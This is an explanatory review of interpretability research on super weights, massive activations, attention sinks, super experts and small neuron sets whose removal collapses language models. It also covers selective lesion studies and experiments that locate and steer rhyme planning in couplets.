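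Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each of nine models. Llama-7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B each have one, Llama-13B and OLMo-1B each have two, Llama-30B has three, OLMo-7B has four and Phi-3-mini has six. Most are in early layers. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B have them at the same coordinates as the original models, so fine-tuning did not move them. They also say that super weights are always in the down-projection, but they searched only there.

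One prompt seems to be enough to find candidate weights in some models. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages and found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes every time. The next most consistent position did so on 63% of passages. Yu and colleagues' list includes only two of OLMo-1B's weights, so a weight that consistently produces large spikes is still only a candidate.

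### What removal does

Yu and colleagues compared the super weight in Llama-7B with 7,000 other large weights, some of which were larger. They used zero-shot benchmarks, in which the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Perplexity, web text | Supplying the last word of a passage | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 73.5% | 70.1% |
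| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 764 | 0.5% | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Without the super weight, but with its activation put back | 721 | 476 | 12.8% | 50.1% |

Perplexity on Wikipedia text rises by a factor of 214, or 2.33 orders of magnitude, which the paper's abstract rounds up to three. The average of 35.1% overstates the damaged model's ability, because most of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns points. The model is almost never right when it has to supply the word itself.

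Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal in five models, using published coordinates for the weights, and it broke all five. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, perplexity became too large for the software to represent. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet the model still answered 60.5% of four-option science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Ji and colleagues' damaged Qwen3-8B had nearly normal perplexity but scored zero on benchmarks, so neither measure is reliable on its own.

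### How one weight affects every later layer

A super weight creates a spike that Yu and colleagues call a super activation. Later layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the spike stays at the same coordinate and size through most of the network, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%.

Removing a super weight also changes which words the model predicts. Over 500 passages, Llama-7B without its super weight gave "the" about twice its usual probability, the full stop five times and the comma ten times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress such words. But the shift could be a symptom of general damage, since a model that could no longer use its prompt for any reason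 would probably predict the most common tokens.

To measure how much of the damage comes from losing the super activation, the researchers removed the weight and then restored the activation at the layer where it first appears. This recovered about 42% of the lost average accuracy, but perplexity stayed above 700. The 42% may be too high, because the restored scores on two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. None of the other five benchmarks came close to a full recovery, and without HellaSwag and WinoGrande the recovery is 31%. The remaining damage presumably comes from other tokens, because the weight acts at every position in the text and the super activation appears at very few.

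Increasing the weight has a much smaller effect than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0 and 3 and usually found a factor above 1 that slightly improved accuracy. The average gain in Llama-7B was 0.4 points, small enough that picking the best of several factors could explain part of it.

Training only these weights harms the model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained just the 4,096 highest-ranked candidates in OLMo-1B, the model's accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once.

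### Massive activations and attention sinks

Researchers had noticed the spikes before anyone traced them to single weights. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. On a short prompt, Llama 2 7B has at most four of them among about 40,000 values. They occur only at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model writes to coordinate 2533, and the one in Llama 2 13B also writes to a coordinate with massive activations.

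Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. When they instead set the same activations to their average over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The results of zero ablation and mean ablation differ this much because the activations are very large but barely depend on the text. They act as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its result whatever the input.

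The constant affects attention. In many heads, one token, usually the first, receives most of the attention even when its meaning is irrelevant. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that many explanations of sinks start from the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing. If no earlier token is relevant, the head can do the least harm by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is small and varies little.

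A massive activation turns a token into a sink in two steps. First, the model divides each token's vector by a measure of its size before computing attention. If one or two entries are in the hundreds or thousands, all the others end up close to zero, so the token's key and value barely depend on which word it was. Second, the product of an ordinary token's query with this key tends to be slightly positive, while its products with other keys are mostly negative. If the sink scores 1 and each of 20 other tokens scores −4, the sink gets 88% of the attention after the softmax. If the sink lost its massive activation and its score also fell to −4, each of the 21 tokens would get about 5%, and the head would add a mixture of the whole text to the residual stream. This probably explains much of why losing one early weight disrupts so many later layers.

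Sun and colleagues tested the idea by training a small GPT-2 in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value, so that it could attend to something other than a token. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. They did not try this on a large model.

### Super experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Su, Li and colleagues found that a handful of experts produce all the massive activations in such a model (*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026).

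An expert counts as a super expert if the largest value leaving its down-projection is in the top 0.5%, is more than a tenth of the largest such value in the model, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the four largest values are 744, 540, 430 and 63.5. The cut-off is a tenth of 744, or 74.4, so there are three super experts. The same experts stand out on web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code.

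To prune an expert, Su and colleagues skip it whenever the router selects it. They also pruned equal numbers of random experts.

| Model | Super experts | Average score, intact | Without super experts | Without random experts | Perplexity, before and after losing super experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% | 8.70, 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4% | 4.0% | 69.3% | 8.70, 59.86 |
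| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning first | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% | 3.33, 5.18 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.3% | 6.31, 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% | 3.84, 6.23 |

The reasoning models took harder tests, so the rows are not directly comparable, but answer length probably matters too. Most of the direct-answer tests are multiple-choice, while a reasoning model has to write a long chain of steps. Without their super experts, both reasoning models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit on nearly every problem in one mathematics test. DeepSeek-R1 could no longer solve any problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, yet its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, too little to suggest such a failure.

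In Qwen3-30B-A3B, pruning the super experts reduced attention to the first token by around 90% across layers. A large output alone does not make an expert important. Some experts in the last layer also produce extreme values, but removing three of them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, because they come too late in the network to create the massive activations that earlier layers rely on.

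Su and colleagues also found that each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts contains one super weight, and that zeroing only those three weights made the model's output repetitive and uninformative. They suggest that these weights help the model recognise where a text ends, because related features in a smaller model respond to the end-of-text token. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, Wesel (2025) located super weights in the same three experts but found that, at ordinary settings, removing them made the model more likely, not less, to end its message immediately.

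### Are newer models less fragile?

Wesel argues that single points of failure are becoming rarer. Several mixture-of-experts models he tested all had activation spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently when he zeroed those weights. His untested explanation is that most training methods push the router to spread work evenly within small batches, while Qwen3's method does so only over much larger ones, which lets experts specialise. In the other models, spikes remained after he zeroed the candidates, so his search may have missed the weights responsible. Su and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a model with no indispensable weight can still depend on ten experts out of thousands.

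Subramanian and colleagues report that zeroing the two largest weights did not harm five more models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, but they did not look for activation spikes in these models. Su and colleagues did look for spikes in Llama-3.2-1B and found four super weights in layer 1, all fed by the same channel. Removing those weights made the model repeat itself, so for that model at least, the null result came from the search method.

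Better evidence on 2025 models comes from Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*. They score each weight θ by

score = −θ × (gradient of the loss with respect to θ)

This is attribution patching applied to weights, since setting θ to zero changes it by −θ. Zeroing at most two weights per million, chosen by this score, caused Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B to collapse on coding, mathematics and common-sense tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights was enough. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did far less damage. However, the score is unreliable for predicting whether the loss will rise or fall. Zeroing weights with strongly negative scores should lower the loss, but it also broke the models, probably because zeroing a weight is too large a change for a gradient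 to predict.

These results show that newer models can still fail after tiny edits, though possibly for a different reason. Datta and colleagues removed thousands of weights, mostly in the last layers, whereas most super weights are near the start. Larger models seem vulnerable too. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that zeroing a small set of weights that feed the massive activations disrupts Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters, although each set contains thousands of weights.

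Design changes may do more than size to remove this weakness. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned bias that absorbs spare attention, much like Sun and colleagues' modified GPT-2, and LongCat-Flash's developers added training penalties to suppress sinks and massive activations. These models should have no super weights if such weights matter mainly because they create sinks. Their weights are public, so outside researchers can test this, which they cannot do for leading commercial models.

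## Small sets of neurons on which every tested ability depends

Some models keep working when any one neuron is removed but fail when a few particular neurons are removed together. To find such sets, Qin and colleagues look for neurons that react strongly when noise disturbs the input, while Ji and colleagues look for neurons that stay highly active whatever the task. Both groups find small sets whose removal reduces the model's score to zero on every benchmark they ran. But the two kinds of set behave differently, and the term "collapse" covers several kinds of damage.

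### Two search procedures

Qin and colleagues need only one short text, a 30-token extract from Wikipedia.

1. Run the model on the text and store every neuron's activation.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings, run the model again and store the new activations. Do this 100 times.
3. Score each neuron by how far the noise moves its activation on average: score = (1/100) Σ |a_clean − a_noisy|.
4. Set the top-scoring neuron to zero and measure perplexity on the same text. Then zero the top two, the top three and so on, and stop when perplexity has risen tenfold.

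The noise has a standard deviation of 5, while the entries of a Llama model's embeddings are usually far smaller than 1, so the noise practically replaces the text. The score therefore compares a neuron's activation on real text with its activation on meaningless vectors.

Ji and colleagues start from four prompts instead.

1. Give the model a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a coding task and a word problem in Chinese.
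2. Let it write a full answer to each, and average the size of every neuron's activation over the tokens it writes.
3. Within each matrix of each layer, list the most active neurons for each prompt. Keep only those that appear on all four lists.
4. Rank the survivors, zero a small fraction from the top and run the benchmarks. Repeat with larger fractions.

Step 3 is a strict filter. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 neurons and each of the four lists holds the top 1%. If the lists were independent, the expected number of neurons on all four would be 4,096 × 0.01⁴, or about 0.00004. Any neuron that passes is therefore almost certainly active for a reason the four tasks share.

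Both groups enlarge the set until the model fails, so failure was inevitable, and the interesting result is how few neurons it takes. That number is only an upper limit on the minimum needed, because both searches add neurons in ranked order and never test combinations that skip some.

### What each group counts

Qin and colleagues count about 226 million neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 180 times the 1,245,184 that Ji and colleagues count. Ji and colleagues' total is 32 layers × (2 × 14,336 + 2 × 4,096 + 2 × 1,024), which covers two MLP matrices and the four attention matrices in each layer. Qin and colleagues do not state their counting rule, but their totals for models with 1, 8 and 72 billion parameters are all about 115 times the number of channels in the model. They probably count each channel once per token position in a text about 115 tokens long.

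Masking a channel removes it at every position, so the five critical neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model are better described as five out of roughly 2 million. This share is still tiny, but it is 115 times the published rate.

The groups also seem to mean different things by a neuron in the down-projection. In Ji and colleagues' calculations, that matrix has 14,336 neurons per layer, which matches its number of inputs. For Qin and colleagues, a neuron appears to be one of the matrix's 4,096 outputs, so zeroing it removes everything that layer's MLP adds to one coordinate of the residual stream.

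### Three to 45 neurons in 21 models

Qin and colleagues found a critical set in all 21 models they searched, with between 3 and 45 neurons. The damage varied enormously.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, before and after | Rise in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98, 6.25 × 10²¹ | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41, 3.86 million | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23, 22,400 | 3.3 |
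| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36, 807 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40, 101 | 1.1 |

The paper's abstract attributes a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure belongs to Gemma-7B. The rise for the 72-billion-parameter model was just over three orders of magnitude. The paper also calls the pattern universal, but this claim depends on a fairly low threshold of a tenfold rise. When the threshold was a hundredfold rise, the search on Qwen2.5-32B went past 1,000 neurons without reaching it.

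In the worst cases, masking these neurons reduced a model's score to zero on all seven benchmarks. This happened to Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and a third model of similar size. When asked for the capital of France, the masked Llama model wrote a row of backslashes, and the masked Qwen model wrote a jumble of symbols and Chinese characters.

The critical neurons lie mostly in the down-projections of the first and last layers. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the group reports that the search returned the same three neurons for each of 16 texts in five languages. The results were unstable on texts shorter than about ten tokens. The critical neurons also seem to form during pretraining. The seven found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were just as critical in the older base model Llama-3-70B, where masking them raised perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million.

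As controls, the group masked up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by activation, or by gradient, and reported only modest damage. In another control, masking the 1,000 most sensitive neurons in the up-projections of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307. The group calls this increase mild, but it exceeds their own tenfold threshold. The same figures appear in a second table as the result of masking random neurons in a different matrix, so at least one table is mislabelled.

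### Four neurons that fail only together

For two small models, Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical neurons and measured perplexity.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| Any one | 18.12 to 18.48 | 13.44 to 13.67 |
| Any two | 18.98 to 19.68 | 13.86 to 14.19 |
| Any three | 22.69 to 24.85 | 15.39 to 30.22 |
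| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the smaller model, masking all four neurons together raises perplexity to about 80,000 times what it would be if their effects were independent. Masking them one at a time multiplies perplexity by 1.031, 1.022, 1.028 and 1.011. Independent effects would therefore multiply it by the product of these numbers, 1.095, giving a perplexity of 19.6.

Testing neurons one at a time would not single out any of these four. On the logarithmic scale where a critical set scores at least 1, the one whose masking does the most damage scores 0.013 on its own. In the larger model, masking one of the neurons slightly improves perplexity, from 13.47 to 13.44. But when the other three are already masked, masking that same neuron raises perplexity from 18.6 to 386,563.

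Testing pairs would not have helped much, because none of the twelve pairs in the two models raises perplexity by more than 10%. Gradient-based scores have the same weakness, because they estimate each neuron's effect while all the others are working. Testing every group of four is infeasible, since the down-projections of Llama-3.2-1B have 32,768 outputs in total, which form about 48 quadrillion such groups.

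In these two models, any one of the four neurons is enough to keep perplexity below 31, so they behave more like backups for one another than like the tightly coupled circuit that Qin and colleagues suggest critical neurons form. In such a circuit, each neuron depends on the others, so losing any one would stop the rest from working.

The critical neurons may matter because they create an attention sink. Su and colleagues found four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B that carry one channel's output to different coordinates of the residual stream, and the four critical neurons may be those same coordinates. One very large entry can be enough to turn a token into a sink, which would explain why any one of the four neurons suffices. That there are four of each could be a coincidence, but a rescaling test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also supports this explanation. Setting its seven critical neurons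 to zero raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.85 million, while reversing their signs without changing their size raised it only to 25.8, and halving them raised it to 6.1. If the neurons carried detailed information in their exact values, reversing or halving them should have done more damage.

Qin and colleagues reject the idea that these neurons are "scale outliers", because perplexity was nearly identical in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. This result rules out rounding error, but the neurons could still matter because their activations are very large.

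### Neurons that are active in every task

Ji and colleagues found keystone neurons in 19 models. The sets range from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, or from 0.002% to 0.24% of all neurons by their count. In every model, setting these neurons to zero reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took 90 neurons, compared with about 144,000 when neurons were chosen at random.

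Large weights alone do not explain why the tested abilities depend on these neurons. A control that removed the 90 neurons with the largest weights from the same model lowered its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 0.713 to 0.676. Neurons with large weights matter more in some models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same control lowered MMLU from 0.757 to 0.452 and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 0.748 to 0.108.

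To test whether the set of neurons depends on the prompts, the researchers repeated the search with five separate groups of four prompts. They compared the resulting sets by intersection over union, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of 90 neurons that share 86 score 86/94, or 91%. The average was 97% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at least 73% for every model. All the prompts came from the same four benchmarks, so this is evidence of stability only within those four kinds of task.

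The sets are much less stable between versions of a model. Mixtral-8x7B has 151 keystone neurons before instruction tuning and 6,400 after it. Gemma-3-1B has 218 before and 96 after, and many of the 96 were not in the original set. Ji and colleagues say that later training mainly "thickens" a set formed in pretraining. This fits most of the model families they studied, but Mixtral's 42-fold increase seems too large to describe as thickening.

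In two Qwen2.5 models, multiplying the outputs of keystone neurons by a factor moderately above or below 1 caused steep drops in performance, while random neurons could be rescaled over a much wider range without such drops. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron's activation with its average over a response and, separately, with its value at the first token the model wrote. Every benchmark score was zero in both tests. The scores were also zero when they replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same matrix.

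The massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied could be set to their averages without harm, so keystone neurons are probably something different, though neither paper compares its neurons with the other's. Keystone neurons must carry information that changes from token to token, even though the paper that identified them finds that their activations vary unusually little relative to their size. Small departures from a large average could carry this information.

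Ji and colleagues also tested whether a model can be trained well by updating only its keystone neurons. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics examples, once updating every weight and once updating only the weights of its keystone neurons. Updating every weight lowered the model's MATH500 score from 49.6% to 31.4% and its MMLU score from 70.9% to 62.5%. When only the keystone neurons were updated, the scores were 51.2% and 69.8%. The gain on MATH500 is eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

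Other gains were larger. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct rose from 29.3% to 50.3% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 45.0% after full training. On a test of recognising unsafe content, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 71.5% to 82.8%, compared with 75.7% after full training. Updating few weights clearly protected the 8-billion-parameter model from the damage caused by full training, but the paper reports no run that trained an equal number of random neurons. That control matters because when Subramanian and colleagues used it in their study of super weights, training random weights gave better results.

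### Four neurons in a model that describes images

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Minimal neuron ablation triggers catastrophic collapse in the language core*, searched two models that take both pictures and text. Each consists of a vision encoder, a connecting module and a language model with 7 billion parameters. They showed the models pictures from ten categories, such as dogs and cars, asked for a description, and scored each neuron by

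score = average of |gradient|^α × |activation|

Setting α = 0 removes the gradient, so only activation matters. The experiments used this setting for LLaVA-1.5 and α = 1 for the other model, InstructBLIP.

Masking four down-projection outputs in LLaVA-1.5 destroyed its descriptions in all ten categories, and so did masking five gate-projection neurons. The model then wrote nothing or repeated the same characters. Two of the four down-projection neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30 of the model's 32 layers, numbered from 0. Qin and colleagues also found most of theirs near the ends of the model.

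InstructBLIP broke only after losing 1,000 to 14,400 down-projection neurons, depending on the category, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. The different ranking formula may partly explain the large number. InstructBLIP's language model also descends from Llama-7B, which fails when it loses one super weight, so a search that needs a thousand neurons has probably missed a smaller set that would also break the model.

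Models with damaged vision components still wrote fluent text, but their descriptions stopped matching the pictures. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17% to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder to cause this, and perplexity then rose at most about fourfold. In InstructBLIP's connecting module, masking 30 to 150 of 9,216 neurons was enough, so a model's ability to describe images can depend on a small set of neurons.

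### What "collapse" measures

Perplexity and benchmark scores are inconsistent with each other in several of Ji and colleagues' models, including Qwen3-8B. Masking the keystone neurons reduced MMLU and MATH500 scores to zero in every row, so the table lists only the scores before masking and after masking the same number of random neurons.

| Model | Web-text perplexity, intact | Without keystone neurons | Without random neurons | MMLU, intact and without random neurons | MATH500, intact and without random neurons |
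|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 0.821, 0.824 | 0.942, 0.638 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.9 | 37.0 | 21.2 | 0.320, 0.312 | 0.276, 0.258 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 69.2 | 521 | 501 | 0.477, 0.458 | 0.816, 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.8 | 522 | 11.8 | 0.713, 0.706 | 0.496, 0.486 |

The DeepSeek model has almost the same perplexity after either kind of masking, but one version scores zero on MMLU and the other scores nearly as well as the intact model. Some of the perplexity figures are also hard to believe. For example, random masking appears to improve Qwen2.5-0.5B's perplexity by a third.

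The zeros on MMLU probably mean that the damaged models could not produce the fixed-format final line that the prompt requires. As more neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were masked at random, its MMLU score fell gradually below the 25% expected from guessing, to 21% with about 43,000 neurons masked, 4% with 101,000, and zero with 144,000.

Qin and colleagues use even stricter rules for some tests and very lenient ones for others. On a general-knowledge test with ten options, they accept only one exact sentence. Their coding score is the share of responses that contain recognisable code, whether or not the code works. One of their mathematics scores counts any response with at least two of six signs of reasoning, such as a plus sign or the word "therefore". Failing such easy tests is good evidence that the model's text has lost all form. A model in that state would fail whatever abilities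 it retained, so the failures are poor evidence that the masked neurons support coding or mathematics.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing the probabilities that the damaged model gives to the four answer letters, which doesn't require the model to write fluently. None of the three papers reports this comparison.

Lu and colleagues found that LLaVA's descriptions of pictures deteriorated before its perplexity rose sharply. They masked the model's five gate-projection neurons one after another and measured how well each description matched its picture. Masking the first four lowered the score for pictures of cars from 31 to 21, the level of a random pairing, while perplexity stayed stable. Masking the fifth multiplied perplexity by about 3,800.

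Masking random neurons as a control can also lower scores. It reduced MATH500 scores by at least 0.14 in every Qwen3 and DeepSeek model that Ji and colleagues tested, and by at most 0.06 in all the others. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend to write long solutions, in which small errors have more time to accumulate. Masking a keystone set still does far more damage, but part of any drop on long problems would come from losing that many neurons, whichever ones they were.

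The choice of measure also helps explain why ranking neurons by activation works for Ji and colleagues and for LLaVA but does poorly in Qin and colleagues' comparison. In five of the 19 models, the keystone set does not raise perplexity tenfold on either test text, so the stricter rule would not count it as critical. The measure cannot be the whole explanation, because 90 neurons chosen by activation raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 44-fold. Ji and colleagues rank neurons within each matrix and require high activation on four tasks, which may stop a few matrices with large values from filling the list. Qin and colleagues' comparison also used much larger models.

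### Most lesions are selective

Most groups of neurons are not needed for every tested ability. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

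For each task, they used attribution patching to estimate how much every MLP neuron contributes to the difference between the two answers, and kept the top 0.1%. This would be 459 neurons in Llama 3.1-8B, which they did not test. They then ran each of the other 45 tasks with those neurons set to their values from the partner prompt, which makes 46 × 45 = 2,070 combinations.

| Domain whose neurons they ablated | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
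|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All combinations | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Ablating language neurons caused grammatical errors but mostly left the reasoning intact, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The overall loss of 25.9% is higher than the loss in three of the four domains, presumably because formal reasoning contributes the most pairs of tasks. The evidence for specialised neurons is weaker in social reasoning, where the loss within the domain is only 7.9%.

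The domains are loose groupings. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined neurons, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. For two sets of 459 neurons, that is about 105 in common within a domain and 27 across domains. To check whether shared vocabulary could explain the grouping, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. This analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

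Keystone neurons could exist despite these results, because the method would rarely select one. Attribution patching depends on a difference in activation between two prompts, so a neuron with an activation of 400 on both scores zero, even if the model depends on it. The high, steady neurons that Ji and colleagues describe would score low. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the selected neurons to zero, which suggests that few of them were keystone neurons. Each task also requires only the next token after a prompt, so the main scores could miss damage to long answers, such as the drop on MATH500 that random masking caused.

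Much larger lesions can be selective too. When Roll and colleagues zeroed at least three quarters of a single matrix, the type of symptom depended partly on the layer's depth. Lesions in early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning, while lesions around 60% of the way through the model had more effect on fluency and word form.

Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect, although Qin and colleagues place some of their critical neurons there. Both findings might hold if the late neurons matter only after the early ones are gone. Roll and colleagues saw this kind of joint dependence in the 7-billion-parameter model that had withstood damage to any single layer. When they zeroed a quarter of the gate-projection weights in several layers at once, 41% of the responses got stuck in repetition. The figure stayed near 2% when they damaged the matrix that computes attention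 keys instead.

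## Changing the rhyme of a poem from inside the model

Rhyme experiments are meant to change only the last word of one line, much less than the lesions above change. Couplets suit this work because the first line sets the sound the second must end with, several words before the model writes that ending, and because anyone can check the result by reading it. The researchers are looking for a planning site, a token position where the model represents a word it will write later and where changing that representation changes the word. Both conditions are necessary because, in some models, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations at a position where replacing them has almost no effect on the rhyme.

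### The carrot couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model chose the most likely token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write this line in two ways. It could improvise, writing whatever follows naturally until it reaches the end, and only then look for a word that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise.

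They traced "rabbit" backwards through the transcoder features that Ameisen and colleagues had built for this model. They used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output. The trace led back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the model has written any of the second line. Features active at "it", the end of the first line, switch on features for words with that sound, and these switch on the "rabbit" and "habit" features. When the model reaches the end of the second line, the "rabbit" and "habit" features raise another group of features that make "rabbit" the next word.

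An attribution graph describes the transcoder substitute rather than Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea on Haiku itself. They first suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. The model could then write "His hunger was a powerful habit", a line quoted in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). The couplet still rhymes, presumably because the second candidate and the features for the sound remained.

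Next the researchers tried a word with no connection to the poem. In another poem they had found a feature that is active for "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", added "green", and measured the probability that the line would end in a different word. They repeated this at one token position after another, and it had an effect only at the newline. Suppression could hardly have worked elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there. Adding "green" is the more informative part of the test, because it introduces something new wherever it is applied. The test shows that features for particular words act from the newline. It does not show that "it" carries no information about the rhyme, because the graph starts from features at "it".

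The newline features also affect the words before the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for "like", in the middle of the line, and found that the same "rabbit" features contributed to it. Those features activate comparison features, which tend to be active just before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this transition into one that suits "habit". When they let the model rewrite the whole line, sampling 500 versions for each intervention, the sentence structure changed to lead to the new ending.

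### The edited line keeps its sense and loses its rhyme

To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 out of 50 if they tried both words in every poem. They print four poems as examples of success, and these are the words that end each line:

| First line | Second line, original | Second line, "green" injected | Second line, "rabbit" injected |
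|---|---|---|---|
| light | night | green | rabbit |
| fall | all | green | hare |
| delight | might | green | rabbit |
| Claude | flawed | green | rabbit |

All four original couplets rhyme, but none of the eight edited ones do. The edited lines are otherwise good. For example, a poem about moonlight now ends "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is grammatical and suits the scene. The edit therefore changes the last word, and the model adapts the rest of the line to that word's meaning. The 70% success rate counts only the last word, so it doesn't reflect the lost rhymes.

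Oddly, Lindsey and colleagues list "hare" as a success, although the line does not end in "rabbit". This suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word. If so, there is little reason to expect it to produce words with a particular sound.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or the model did not plan, and they could not tell which. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on it and have looked for the same mechanism in open models.

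### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues avoid transcoders, which take days of computing to train even for a modest model. They group words into rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and compute a steering vector for each pair of families:

v = 1.5 × (average activation on lines ending in the target rhyme − average activation on lines ending in the original rhyme)

The steering method adds v to the residual stream at one token and one layer, and the model then writes the second line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, 85 for computing the averages and 20 for testing. With 50 completions per test line, each pair of families gave 1,000 couplets. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it instead wrote "Soaring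 above bathed in a golden light".

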